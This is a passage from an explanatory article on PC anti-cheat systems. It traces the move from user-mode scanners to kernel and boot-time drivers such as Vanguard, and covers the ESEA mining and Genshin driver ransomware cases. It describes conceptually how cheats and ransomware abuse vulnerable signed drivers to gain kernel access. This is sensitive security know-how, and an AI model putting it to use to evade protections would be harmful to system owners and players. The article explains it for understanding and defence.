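# Kernel-level anti-cheat and protection on computers the attacker owns

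## What a cheat needs, and who controls the computer

Anti-cheat software is the part of an online game that prevents or detects cheating. Game companies install it on players' computers, run it together with their own servers, and ban the cheaters they catch. A cheat is software or hardware that gives a player information or actions that the game does not allow. Since about 2000, the two sides have competed for deeper control of the personal computer. Anti-cheat software first ran within the game, then moved into the core of the operating system, then began running as soon as the machine starts, and then began using security chips that report how the machine started. Cheats have moved to deeper levels too, and some now run outside the computer. The contest matters outside gaming because it is a long public trial of ways to protect a program or a secret on a machine that belongs to the attacker.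 A company that places a valuable AI model on a customer's hardware has the same problem.

### One match, two aims of protection

When an opponent in Valorant, Riot Games' ten-player shooter, waits behind a wall, the player's screen shows only the wall. In the simplest design, the server still sends the opponent's position to the player's computer many times a second. The computer has to draw him the instant he steps out, and if it requested his position only then, the answer would arrive too late. The game therefore keeps the position in memory, where a wallhack can read it and draw the opponent's outline over the wall without modifying the game.

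An aimbot aims or fires for the player. It uses similar data to turn the player's view onto the target. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of cheats for 11 popular shooters, reports that newer aimbots imitate the way a person moves the crosshair so that other players and detection software are less likely to notice them.

An anti-cheat has to protect both secrecy, meaning that nobody reads the data, and integrity, meaning that nobody changes the program or what it has stored. Secrecy is much harder to protect. For integrity, the server can calculate the state of the game itself instead of relying on the player's computer. Riot Games built Valorant on the principle that a server must never trust a player's computer about the state of the match. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a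 small experiment with a number-guessing game by a researcher named Lehtonen. At first, the player's computer calculated who had won a battle and reported the result, so a cheater could win by altering or replaying one network packet. Lehtonen then had the server recompute the result, and the same tampering no longer worked.

A server can reject false reports, but this doesn't stop cheats that only read memory. A wallhack, for example, copies a position out of memory and sends no report. The server's only remedy is to send less information to the player's computer.

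Paul Chamberlain, who led the anti-cheat work on Valorant, built such a remedy under the name Fog of War. Before each update, the server checks whether a player could see a given opponent, and if not, it withholds the opponent's position. His prototype traced a single line from the player's camera to the opponent's centre. When a door or a ledge hid the centre but not the rest of the body, the opponent appeared too late. So he enlarged the box around each opponent by the opponent's velocity multiplied by a look-ahead time somewhat longer than the expected network delay. With an invented look-ahead of a tenth of a second, for example, an opponent running at five metres a second counts as visible half a metre early. Chamberlain finally replaced the line tracing with a table, computed in advance, that lists which small cells of the map are visible from which others. If any part of one cell is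 visible from any part of the other, the server sends the position. The check's share of the server's time per frame fell from half in the first prototype to under 2%.

Sound leaves another gap, because the game can send an enemy's location when the player hears him. GINX TV's *Valorant’s Vanguard anti-cheat sports “Fog of War” system to combat wallhacks* quotes a reply from Riot confirming this. (Vanguard is Riot's anti-cheat software.) A wallhack in Valorant can therefore still show an enemy a little before the player should see him. Chamberlain says Fog of War "drastically reduces" the time for which positions are available. His team measures that time in live matches, but his account gives no figure for what remains. Any fast game has to keep some secret data on the player's computer, and that data has to be protected there.

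### The layers of a PC

How well anyone can protect a game from cheats depends on who controls each part of the computer. The game, the web browser and the simplest cheats are ordinary programs. Each has its own view of memory, and Windows lets one program read another's only with the right permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs beneath these programs. It controls memory and devices and can inspect every ordinary program. Drivers are code that loads into the kernel. They share one memory space, so one driver can overwrite another, and a faulty one can crash the whole computer. A hypervisor runs beneath an operating system and can control what that system sees. The firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer, runs before any of these.

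Devices are outside this order. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without going through the processor, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU controls which parts of memory each device can reach.

Security researchers have a rule that whichever side controls the lower layer has a fundamental advantage, because upper layers depend on what lower layers produce. *SubVirt*, a study by King, Chen and colleagues of malicious software that hides beneath the operating system, states this rule.

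An anti-cheat that runs as an ordinary program can check whether anyone has altered the game's code. It reads the code from memory, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) and compares the hash with the correct value. But the program depends on the kernel for its view of memory, for the list of running programs and for the network services that carry its findings to the server. A cheat in the kernel can supply the original bytes whenever the check reads them and remove itself from the list of running programs, so the check runs normally and finds nothing wrong. The security writer s4dbrd, quoted on the blog hsu.cy, concludes that a kernel cheat could forge the result of any check such an anti-cheat might make.

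Moving the check into the kernel removes the handicap without creating an advantage. King and colleagues argue that when both sides run there, the side that better anticipates the other's design will win. They also went below the kernel by moving existing installations of Windows XP and Linux into virtual machines. From underneath, they could observe keystrokes, network traffic and memory, and security software inside the virtual machines did not detect it. But software at that level reads raw memory and disk blocks rather than the files and variables available to the programs above, so it has to reconstruct what the bytes mean. The author of a wallhack, for example, has to work out which few of several billion bytes are an opponent's coordinates.

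According to *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh and Farber, 1996), the integrity of a layer in a computer system is certain only if something has checked the layers below it and control passes upwards only after those checks. This induction starts from the presumption that the hardware is valid. That is a fair presumption for a bank's server, since the attacker is usually somewhere else, but a cheater has the hardware on his desk. Two later technologies, the TPM and remote attestation, try to strengthen this starting point. The TPM is a security chip or firmware component that stores measurements of what the machine booted and signs reports of them. In remote attestation, a server checks such a signed report.

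### Signed drivers and a guarded kernel

According to Microsoft's *Driver signing*, 64-bit versions of Windows since Vista load a kernel driver only if it is signed, and since Windows 10 the signature must come from Microsoft's developer portal. For years Windows still trusted drivers from an older scheme, the cross-signed program, whose certificates have since expired. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* says the April 2026 security update ends that trust by default. The FPS Review's *Microsoft’s April 2026 Windows Update Ends Trust for Cross-Signed Kernel Drivers* reports that the change is gradual. Windows first observes for 100 hours of use and two or three restarts without blocking anything, and it does not start blocking while an old driver keeps loading. If that is right, an owner can prevent the new rule from taking effect by keeping one such driver in use.

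Windows also has kernel patch protection, which halts the system with an error if a driver modifies the kernel's code or certain central tables. Microsoft acknowledges in its FAQ, *Kernel patch protection*, that the feature closes one route of attack and "is not a panacea". Because it checks only for such modifications, it does not detect a driver that only reads the game's memory.

Microsoft designed both rules for an owner who wants to keep hostile code out, but a cheater wants to run it on his own computer. He can start Windows in its test mode, which accepts drivers he has signed himself, although an anti-cheat can detect that mode and keep the game from starting. He can also load a vulnerable signed driver, which is a legitimate driver with a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the kernel. The driver's signature is genuine, but it identifies where the driver came from and doesn't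 guarantee that the code is sound.

### The buyer and the expert

The literature on software protection calls someone in the cheater's position a man-at-the-end attacker, meaning one who controls the computer that runs the protected program. The name plays on the man in the middle, who sits on the network between two computers he doesn't control. Cryptography deals well with the man in the middle because he doesn't have the key, whereas the man at the end owns the computer that stores it.

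*A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (De Sutter, 2025) lists emulators, debuggers and custom operating systems among this attacker's tools. It concludes that complete prevention is impossible in current practice, and that an attacker with enough time and resources always succeeds. According to *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025), the defender can rely only on protections inside the software and on trusted servers elsewhere.

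Collins and colleagues think this general case is too pessimistic for games. Their attacker is a cheat seller's customer, who runs an unaltered copy of Windows because a seller cannot realistically ask customers to install a modified operating system. The cheat has no signature from Microsoft, whereas the anti-cheat may have one and run in the kernel, so the defender starts with the lower layer. Collins and colleagues therefore conclude that the defence should succeed if the kernel protections of Windows work correctly and the game and the anti-cheat are well written, a conclusion nobody could draw for the general attacker. They found cheats on sale for every game they studied, so those conditions do not hold in practice. But the failures are defects that engineers can repair. Microsoft can stop trusting a flawed driver, and an anti-cheat can refuse to run beside it.

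The expert is a different opponent, who will replace firmware, run Windows on top of a hypervisor he wrote, or connect a device to the memory. Even flawless anti-cheat code is not enough against him, because it runs on layers he controls. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) makes a similar distinction between attackers who exploit software flaws and a physical intruder, who takes the device offline for a while and can then read and write any memory location, including protected memory.

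How reassuring the restricted model is depends on what the attacker wants. An expert may spend months taking a game apart on a machine he has modified, but he can sell the resulting cheat only if it runs on many ordinary PCs and keeps working after each update. Opponents' positions are useless a few seconds later, so every buyer has to get past the anti-cheat again in every match. A decryption key, by contrast, has to be extracted only once, on any equipment the expert likes, and everyone else can then have a copy. De Sutter makes the related point that once someone publishes a tool, everyone can reuse it, so the effort that went into it no longer protects anything.

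The line between buyer and expert could also shift over time. Collins and colleagues left cheats that need customised hardware out of their study, but a seller could in principle sell that hardware with instructions.

### Prevention, detection, deterrence

Even if a game company cannot prevent all cheating, a defence may still be worth having if it helps the company detect cheats. Prevention stops a cheat from working, as when the server withholds an opponent's position or Windows refuses to load a driver. Detection lets the company act against the cheater, usually by banning the account or the serial numbers of the player's hardware. It comes too late to hide a position that a wallhack has already read, but a ban protects opponents in later matches. Collins and colleagues note that some games deliberately delay the ban so that the cheater cannot tell which behaviour gave him away.

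Deterrence means that the attacker gives up because the attempt is not worth the effort. De Sutter regards this as the proper goal of protection against a man-at-the-end attacker. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) points out that merely supposing the protection is strong may put attackers off before they begin.

For the buyer of a cheat the sum is short. Let *v* be what a month of cheating is worth to him, *p* the price of the cheat, *q* the chance of a ban within the month, and *L* what a ban would cost him in lost progress, a new account or new hardware. If money is all that holds him back, he buys when

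*v* > *p* + *qL*.

A defence that breaks the cheat for one week in four lowers *v*. One that takes longer to get around raises the cheat developer's costs, and therefore *p*. Better detection raises *q*, and hardware bans raise *L*. None of these has to be perfect to change some buyers' minds. *L* is the weak point, because where a new account is free and takes a minute to open, a banned player loses little beyond the progress in the old one. Overwatch 2, one of the games in the study by Collins and colleagues, requires a new phone number for every account, which makes starting again more of a nuisance.

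Chamberlain describes Riot's strategy similarly in *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*. The company tries to make cheats hard to develop and maintain, and therefore expensive to buy. He expects this to reduce the number of cheaters and capable cheat developers, so that Riot can watch the remaining developers more closely and take them to court. He admits that Riot cannot stop all cheaters immediately, and aims for most players to rarely, if ever, meet one. That target is sensible for a game, because an undetected cheater spoils only some matches, but it would be a poor target for protecting a secret that loses its value the first time it is copied.

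Bans also depend on detecting the cheat, and an anti-cheat that runs as an ordinary program is unlikely to detect one that runs in the kernel.

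## 2000 to 2019: anti-cheat moves into the Windows kernel

### Scanners beside the game

The first widely used anti-cheats for the PC were ordinary programs that searched the player's computer for known cheats. The small American company Even Balance released PunkBuster in 2000, and Valve, the maker of Half-Life and Counter-Strike, released Valve Anti-Cheat in 2002. Both worked much like antivirus software. The company obtained a copy of a cheat, picked out a run of bytes that appeared only in that cheat, and added this pattern to a list. The scanner then searched the computer's memory for every pattern on the list and hashed the game's files and code to check whether anyone had changed them.

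A scanner like this misses any cheat its makers have never seen. Someone who wrote a cheat for himself and a few friends was unlikely to be caught, and a seller whose cheat was on the list could rearrange its code until the pattern no longer matched. Screenshots partly solved this problem. Hawkins (2005), in *World of Warcraft hackers using Sony BMG rootkit*, noted on a security mailing list that a PunkBuster administrator could take a screenshot from a player's computer and look for signs of a wallhack. The outline of an enemy behind a wall is visible whichever program drew it. But the cheater's own computer produces the screenshot, so a cheat that detects the request can briefly stop drawing.

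Blizzard Entertainment's Warden, the anti-cheat for World of Warcraft, was harder to study. Hoglund (2005) reverse-engineered it in *4.5 million copies of EULA-compliant spyware* and found that Blizzard's servers sent it to the player's computer while the game was running. About every 15 seconds, Warden ran and listed the code libraries in use. It also read the titles of open windows and short stretches of other programs' code, hashed them and compared the hashes with a list of known cheats. Blizzard could change these checks without releasing a new version of the game, so cheat authors couldn't rely on studying a single copy of Warden.

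A window title can contain the name of a private document or the subject of an email, and critics called Warden spyware. Ward (2005) reported for the BBC that Blizzard replied it did nothing with the information. Many players seemed happy to accept Warden if it reduced cheating. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that companies disclose such monitoring in licence terms that few people can understand. It also pointed players to a program that lists what Warden reads from other programs. Cheat developers could use the same list to learn what to conceal.

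All three scanners relied on Windows for the list of running programs and the contents of their memory, so a cheat in the kernel could hide from them.

### The Sony rootkit

In 2005 cheaters got unexpected help from the record company Sony BMG. Copy-protection software on some of its music CDs installed a rootkit, a program that hides itself and other programs from the computer's owner. The rootkit was meant to stop customers from finding and removing the copy protection, but it hid any file, running program or registry entry (a setting that Windows stores) whose name began with a certain five-character prefix, no matter who had made it.

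Sony's software used a kernel driver to hide the prefixed names. When a program requests the list of running programs, Windows looks up the kernel function that produces it in a central table. The driver replaced four entries in this table with its own functions. Each one called the original function, removed the prefixed names from the result and returned the rest. Warden therefore received a correctly formatted list that omitted the cheat.

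A World of Warcraft player who had installed the software on Sony's CD could hide a cheat by renaming it. Neowin's *Sony's Rootkit Benefits WOW Hackers*, crediting the security news site SecurityFocus, reported that hackers of the game had confirmed this worked. Mark Russinovich, the Windows specialist who had exposed the rootkit on 31 October 2005, mentioned it four days later in a blog post now available as Microsoft's *More on Sony* (2005). He also warned that Sony's patch for removing the rootkit could crash the computer, because it unloaded the driver while Windows was running, when another program might be about to use one of the driver's functions.

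Neowin probably overstated the case when it said the rootkit could make cheats "impossible to detect". The four functions dealt with files, programs and registry entries, so a recognizable window title would presumably still have revealed a cheat.

The 32-bit versions of Windows that most players used would load such a driver, even unsigned, for anyone with administrator rights, which a cheater has on his own PC. Skilled cheat developers could therefore write their own instead of relying on Sony's. An abstract of a talk about Warden on Digital Podcast describes cheaters adding rootkits to their bots, the programs that play the game for them.

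Kernel patch protection blocked this method on 64-bit Windows, including for makers of security software, who had been changing the same table to watch for malicious programs. Microsoft offered them callbacks instead. A driver registers one of its own functions, and Windows runs it whenever a particular event occurs. Kernel anti-cheats rely heavily on callbacks.

### Inside a kernel anti-cheat

Game studios license BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat instead of writing their own anti-cheat. By the later 2010s, both used a kernel driver. They differ in detail, but each consists of a driver, a background service and a module inside the game. The service runs with high privileges, loads the driver and communicates with the anti-cheat company's servers. The driver monitors the computer from the kernel, and the module checks the game's memory from inside the game.

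When the player starts the game, the service loads the driver and identifies the game to it. The game server admits players only if their anti-cheat reports that it is running, and removes them if the reports stop during the match. This prevents players from cheating by switching off the anti-cheat, unless they can forge its reports.

The driver registers callbacks for new processes (running programs), new threads (separate strands of work within a program) and newly loaded images (files of executable code, including libraries and drivers). It uses them to track which program started which, and which files each one loads. A thread that an outside program starts in the game is suspicious, because a common way to insert a cheat is to copy its code into the game's memory and start a thread there. The driver can use the process callback to block a program from starting. The thread and image callbacks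 only allow detection, so the anti-cheat has to respond in some other way, such as closing the game.

A further callback controls access to the game's memory. A cheat running as a separate program has to call Windows functions to read that memory (Künstner, Olsen and Skejø-Andresen, 2024, *From Exploit to Enforcement*). It must first request a handle to the game, which specifies what the cheat may do, such as read memory, write memory or start a thread. The callback lets the driver remove rights from the handle before Windows issues it. The cheat still gets a handle, but Windows blocks it from reading data such as an opponent's position.

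This can stop a wallhack the company has never seen, but it has gaps. Some parts of Windows need access to the game, and a cheat running inside one of them can use that access. The driver also has to search separately for handles that Windows issued before the callback was in place. Code running in the kernel can bypass the protection because it doesn't need a handle.

The anti-cheat also runs scans that detect injected code but do not block it. Windows normally loads a program's code from files and records which file each region of memory came from. If a cheat's author copies code straight into the game, this does not trigger the image callback, but the code occupies executable memory that belongs to no known module. The anti-cheat searches the game's memory for such regions and flags them. In the kernel, the driver can similarly check whether each thread is running code that belongs to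 a loaded driver. Finding such code does not prove cheating, because chat and recording programs also insert code into games, and some legitimate software generates code as it runs.

An anti-cheat can detect a cheat by what it reads rather than by its code. Künstner and colleagues describe CheatFighter, a 2023 research project that does this. To find opponents, a cheat has to follow a chain of addresses through the game's memory, and this chain stays much the same across game updates and across cheats. CheatFighter extracts the chain from a suspicious program and compares it with the known chain for the game. In the project's tests, it missed only programs that took the addresses directly from static files.

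The anti-cheat sends its findings to the company's servers, where the company can weigh several weak signs of cheating together, using rules the cheater cannot inspect. The company can also send out new checks during a match, as Blizzard did with Warden.

The company may wait weeks after detecting a cheat before it bans the account. Suppose a seller tests ten versions of his cheat on ten accounts. If nine are banned within the hour, he can learn what to change from the version that survived. If the company waits three weeks, he may have sold all ten versions by then, and his customers lose their accounts together. The drawback is that honest players have to put up with the cheaters for those three weeks.

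### Cheats get their own drivers

Some game companies kept their anti-cheats out of the kernel. In *Insecure by Design, Weaponizing Windows against User-Mode Anti-Cheats*, Demirkapi explains how little these anti-cheats can do. They can list running processes and loaded drivers, but they can't open a process that runs with administrator rights or see the windows of another logged-in user. All the ones he tested also allowed Windows to run in test mode, although they could have detected this mode without a driver.

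Where an anti-cheat does refuse to run in test mode, the cheater can use a vulnerable signed driver, which Windows accepts in normal operation. Programs that control fans or change the processor's speed often come with a driver, because ordinary programs cannot reach the hardware directly. The program sends the driver requests to read or write at a given address. The driver should check which program sent the request and which addresses it concerns, but a vulnerable one carries out requests from any program.

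The cheater installs the flawed driver on his own PC, and Windows loads it because the signature is genuine. His cheat can then read the game's memory through the driver. Since the cheat never opens a handle to the game, the anti-cheat has no handle rights to remove. The cheat can also use the driver to write its own code into the kernel and run it there. This code avoids the signature check, which Windows performs only when it loads a driver.

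An anti-cheat that starts with the game may also be too late, because the cheat can already be in the kernel and ready to interfere. Riot Games later responded by loading its driver when the computer boots.

### Signatures and blocklists

A signature shows only where a driver came from, so it stays valid when someone finds a flaw in the code. Publishing a corrected version does not solve the problem, because the attacker can bring a copy of the old file, whose signature is still valid. Discussing an anti-cheat driver from 2020, Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* points out that nobody can erase a driver once it is in circulation.

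Revoking the certificate behind the signature is the obvious response when a thief has stolen a company's signing key. The decision is much harder when a legitimate driver has a flaw, because the key is still secure and revoking the certificate could also disable safe drivers that the company signed with it.

A blocklist is more precise. It identifies particular drivers, for example by their hash or by name and version, and Windows refuses to load them. Windows 11 has turned on such a list by default since its 2022 update, but the owner can switch it off. An owner who wants to keep malware out has little reason to do that, but a cheater has good reason, so an anti-cheat has to check that the list is in force. Künstner and colleagues, who wrote a cheat for Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III to study its anti-cheat, propose enforcing the blocklist as one of several improvements.

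Even an enforced list covers only drivers that someone has found and reported. Microsoft also has to consider honest owners, because blocking a driver could stop their hardware from working. Criminals have adapted to the list. Guardsix, a security company, cites July 2026 research on the malware group Silver Fox, whose software can switch between three vulnerable signed drivers if Microsoft blocks one. Guardsix also reports that a different group exploits newly published driver flaws within days.

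A cheat seller could do the same, but he would have to find each new driver and adapt his cheat to it, and his customers could not use the cheat in the meantime. A blocklist therefore makes cheats harder to maintain and less reliable, but it does not keep them out of the kernel.

### ESEA's bitcoin miner

An anti-cheat driver is as powerful as any other driver, so a player who installs one has to trust the company that wrote it. ESEA, an American company that hosted Counter-Strike matches, charged players $6.95 a month to play on servers protected by its own anti-cheat software. In April 2013 the software began mining bitcoin on players' computers.

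According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* of November 2013, the software gave ESEA full administrative access to those computers. The company did not restrict how its co-founder, Eric Thunberg, and its software developer, Sean Hunczak, used that access. The complaint alleges that the two men created the mining program and that Hunczak ran it on players' graphics cards from 12 to 30 April. The program monitored the mouse and mined only when the player was away. Hunczak then allegedly sold the bitcoins and put the money in his own bank account. The State said the mining affected 14,000 computers and earned $3,500, according to the Washington Examiner's *N.J. AG reaches $1 million settlement with gaming company* (2013).

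Mining does not require kernel access, and any company whose software updates itself could have done the same. But the New Jersey Attorney General also claimed that, from 3 April, ESEA hid code in its kernel driver that recorded which programs players ran, even when they were not using ESEA's services. If a player tried to unload the driver, the complaint alleges, the anti-cheat software loaded the monitoring code again. It also alleges that employees copied files from players' computers in at least several instances.

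A player exposed the miner on 1 May in a forum thread called "WARNING YOU ARE BEING MINED", according to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*. ESEA first replied, in a statement quoted by CoinDesk (2013), that it had tested mining on only two accounts, both belonging to administrators who had agreed to it, but that explanation did not last. Thunberg told players on the forum that their "melted GPUs contributed to a good cause", since the company had given money to charity (The Register, 2013).

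ESEA and Thunberg settled with the State for $1 million, of which they had to pay $325,000. The State suspended the rest on condition that they kept to the terms. The terms forbid them to install software, copy files or monitor anyone's computer without clear notice and explicit permission, and require outside audits of the company's data protection for ten years. ESEA and Thunberg denied the allegations in the settlement, and Thunberg told PCGamesN that the Attorney General's press release showed a deep misunderstanding of the facts and the technology. KitGuru reported that ESEA had dismissed the programmer responsible and promised to tell users about changes to the code.

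Signature checks and blocklists offer little protection in a case like this, because the unwanted code comes from the company whose software the player chose to install. The player has to rely on the company to control its own staff, and according to the complaint, ESEA hardly did so.

### Ransomware and the Genshin Impact driver

An anti-cheat driver can also harm people who have never played the game. In the last week of July 2022, an attacker who already had administrator accounts in an organisation's network copied the anti-cheat driver of Genshin Impact, a popular role-playing game, onto its computers. The driver worked without the game. According to Trend Micro, a small program loaded the driver and gave it a list of antivirus processes, which the driver then shut down from the kernel. Antivirus software can usually resist an ordinary program that tries to close it, but it has no such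 protection against code running in the kernel.

The attacker's installer then failed several times to start the ransomware, even though the antivirus was no longer working. When he ran the commands from a separate script, the ransomware began to encrypt files. He then put the driver, the small program and the ransomware in a shared folder, from which he could spread them to a list of other computers.

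Players had been discussing the driver since shortly after the game's release in September 2020, partly because it stayed on the computer after they uninstalled the game. The researcher Kento Oki published a demonstration in which an ordinary program used the driver to read and write kernel memory. He also reported the flaw to the developer, miHoYo (now HoYoverse). According to Trend Micro, the company did not acknowledge a vulnerability or provide a fix. After Trend Micro's report appeared in August 2022, HoYoverse sent a statement, now at the top of PC Gamer's *Ransomware abuses Genshin Impact's kernel mode anti-cheat to bypass antivirus protection*, saying it was working on the case and would find a solution as soon as possible.

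The official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2020-36603* (2022), gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 and notes that someone with administrator rights must first install the driver. This requirement did not protect the organisation, because the attacker already had those rights and needed the driver only to reach the kernel. It would not stop a cheater either, because he is the administrator of his own PC.

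Another anti-cheat driver has since turned out to have a similar flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61155* (2025) describes how a program without administrator rights can make the driver shut down any process, including security software. Beardslee (2026), in *CVE-2025-61155 and Interlock ransomware*, names Hotta as the developer and confirms that the driver is signed. SC Media, citing an analysis by the security company Fortinet, reports that the Interlock ransomware group used the driver to shut down security software in attacks on schools and other education organisations in the United States and Britain.

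Drivers like these are useful to cheaters too. The Genshin Impact driver gave any program on the computer access to kernel memory, so a cheater could in principle have used it to get past another game's anti-cheat.

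## 2020 to 2025: loading at boot, and cheats that run beneath Windows

A kernel anti-cheat that starts with the game has no record of what ran before it. A cheater can use a vulnerable signed driver to get a cheat into the kernel, then unload the driver before opening the game. The driver is then no longer on the list of loaded drivers, but the cheat is still in memory. Koskinas, who works on Riot Games' Vanguard, calls this the "Who Loads First?" problem in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*. Riot designed Vanguard to load first.

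### A driver that starts with Windows

Riot Games' */dev/null* announced the driver in early 2020, before the release of Valorant. *A Message About Vanguard From Our Security & Privacy Teams* (Hymes, Hillick and colleagues, 2020) describes three components, which are a client, Riot's servers and the kernel driver. The client runs as an ordinary program and looks for cheats during the game. Riot's servers send the client instructions on what to look for. The driver checks the computer's memory and state for the client and makes sure that nobody has tampered with the client. If the client cannot find the driver, it treats the PC as untrusted and Valorant will not run.

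Vanguard's driver loads when Windows starts. Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev* in 2024, says that no program calls it and that it makes no network connection until the player opens a Riot game. Until then, it monitors for anything that would break Windows' defences. When the game starts, the client gets the result from the driver, and the player can connect to the game server if the driver has detected nothing. The owner can switch the driver off at any time, but then has to restart the PC before playing, because there is no record of which drivers loaded while Vanguard was off.

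Vanguard does much of this watching by comparing drivers with a list of vulnerable ones that cheaters favour. The list is on the player's PC, so the comparison works without a connection to Riot. In 2020, Vanguard stopped the listed drivers from loading. One of them controlled the lighting on a keyboard, and cheaters were using it to load their own code into the kernel. Riot blocked the driver until its developers released a new version, and Vanguard got a reputation for breaking keyboards. Koskinas's 2026 account describes a gentler response, in which Vanguard unloads itself when a listed driver appears. The keyboard's lighting still works, but the owner can't play until he restarts without that driver.

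Like Microsoft's blocklist, the list covers only flawed drivers that someone has already found. Koskinas says cheaters have hundreds of flawed drivers to choose from. Vanguard also loads too late to stop a bootkit, which is malicious software that takes over the start-up process and alters Windows as it loads. A bootkit can switch off the signature check and kernel patch protection before any driver runs.

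League of Legends, an older Riot game, allows a rough comparison of play with and without Vanguard. It had used an anti-cheat with no driver for nearly six years before Riot added Vanguard in 2024. According to mirageofpenguins, in the months before the change, up to one game in 15 included a bot or a player using a script to automate play, and in some regions it was one in five. Riot Games' */dev* retrospective later reported more than 175,000 bans and a scripter in only one ranked game in 200.

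The earlier figures include bots, so they are not quite comparable with the later ones, and none of the figures includes cheaters whom Riot missed. The retrospective also says that the rate in ranked games had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years, so it had been that low before, without Vanguard. Riot also required a TPM on Windows 11, made it harder to play in a virtual machine and moved more of its checks to the server at the same time, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much loading at boot contributed.

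### The comparison with rootkits

Kernel anti-cheats were common by 2020, and Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye also blocked vulnerable drivers. PC Gamer's *The controversy over Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat software, explained* attributes the outcry over Vanguard partly to Riot's publicity for its anti-cheat work and partly to the decision to start Vanguard with Windows. A driver that loads at boot is present even on days when the owner doesn't play, so an attacker has more time to exploit any flaw in it. Rutgers University's *Part 1*, from a course on malware, warns that the attacker could then reach other devices on the same network, including a work computer used at home.

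In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) tried to measure how closely four anti-cheat systems resemble rootkits. They drew seven criteria from research on rootkits, gave each system one point for every criterion it met, and called any system with four or more points rootkit-like. One of the four, FACEIT AC, protects matches on a separate competitive platform for games such as Counter-Strike.

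| Criterion | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT AC | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades or deceives other software | no | no | yes | yes |
| Disguises its own code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Starts with the operating system or earlier | no | no | yes | yes |
| Allows remote access and control | yes | no | no | no |
| Sends information from the computer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | no | no | no | no |
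| Is hard to remove | no | no | yes | no |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Dorner and Klausner relied on what security researchers and cheat developers had already published, some of it in forum posts, and awarded a point only where they saw clear evidence. Vanguard earned its point for evasion by hiding part of the computer's memory. Each time the processor switches threads, the driver checks whether the new thread has permission to use the hidden pages. A program that tries to read them without permission crashes. FACEIT AC earned the same point because it refuses to run in a virtual machine, as malware often does to avoid analysis.

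The totals depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Vanguard meets four, just enough to count as rootkit-like, so leaving out any one of them would have changed its classification. Riot can also disable or uninstall Vanguard remotely, which could have earned it a fifth point. Dorner and Klausner decided that this was not real remote control, but they warn that an attacker who hijacked the feature could reach the kernel. For comparison, they scored Flame, a rootkit discovered in the Middle East in 2012. Flame got five points, the same as FACEIT AC, but two of them were for remote control and manipulating network traffic, neither of which they found in FACEIT AC.

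Supporters of these designs can reply that anti-cheat software needs them to work. An anti-cheat that starts late cannot check what loaded earlier, and one that a cheater can freely read and alter will soon stop working. The seven criteria also leave out the owner's consent. Sony's rootkit hid from people who only wanted to play a CD, whereas Vanguard appears in the Windows list of installed programs, and anyone willing to give up Valorant can remove it.

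That reply explains why Vanguard resembles a rootkit, but the player still has to trust Riot. Dorner and Klausner point out that the disguise that keeps cheat developers from studying the driver also hinders independent researchers. Hymes and colleagues say that internal and external experts have reviewed Vanguard, that the driver itself sends no information to Riot, and that the company pays outsiders who report flaws. By 2020 it had paid almost two million dollars for such reports across all its products, and it offered larger rewards for flaws in Vanguard. Some of the outsiders best able to judge the driver have ties to the industry. secret.club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020), a reply to Vanguard's critics, begins with the writer's disclosure that he had taken part in Riot's reward programme. He adds that many of the security researchers in his group work as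 consultants, some of them for anti-cheat companies.

FACEIT AC's treatment of Windows' own defences is harder to justify. According to Dorner and Klausner, it told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that checks code before the kernel may run it. Memory integrity helps keep hostile drivers out, so players had to make their computers easier to attack to join a match. Dorner and Klausner found no instructions for restoring the old settings after uninstalling the software. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* reports that since June 2026 players can have Vanguard load only with the game, provided that memory integrity and several other protections are on.

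### What European privacy law covers

Alangari and Alharbi summarise an analysis by the researcher Greidanus, who applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Article 5(3) of its ePrivacy Directive to anti-cheat software on players' computers. Under Article 5(3), a company needs a user's informed consent to read information on their device, unless it strictly needs that information to provide a service the user has requested.

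Greidanus argues that this exception generally does not cover an anti-cheat that looks beyond the game, for example by inspecting other programs, taking screenshots or reading the computer's record of internet addresses it has recently looked up. The company would therefore need informed consent, and he doubts that most companies get it. Their policies typically say that the software may "monitor RAM" or detect unauthorised programs, but not that it loads into the kernel, reads other programs' memory or may take screenshots. He concludes that many anti-cheats are, in legal terms, functionally equivalent to spyware or rootkits.

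No court has to follow this legal argument, but it exposes a weakness in how companies inform players. A company could fix part of the problem by describing its software plainly. It would still be debatable whether a player consents freely if refusing means losing access to a game he has paid for.

The argument applies equally to anti-cheats outside the kernel. Blizzard's Warden ran as an ordinary program and read the titles of players' windows. A boot driver that only compares other drivers with a list collects much less information about the computer's owner. Lehtonen, whose ratings Alangari and Alharbi reproduce, rated kernel drivers two out of four for non-invasiveness and software that searches for known cheat programs one out of four. Mirageofpenguins defends Vanguard's driver by arguing that Riot could already see everything it needed without one. That is a fair defence of the driver,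 but it also means that keeping an anti-cheat out of the kernel does little for the player's privacy.

### Reading the game from underneath

No matter how early Vanguard loads, a hypervisor can already be running beneath Windows. The hypervisor can read the game's memory because it controls how the addresses Windows uses map to physical memory.

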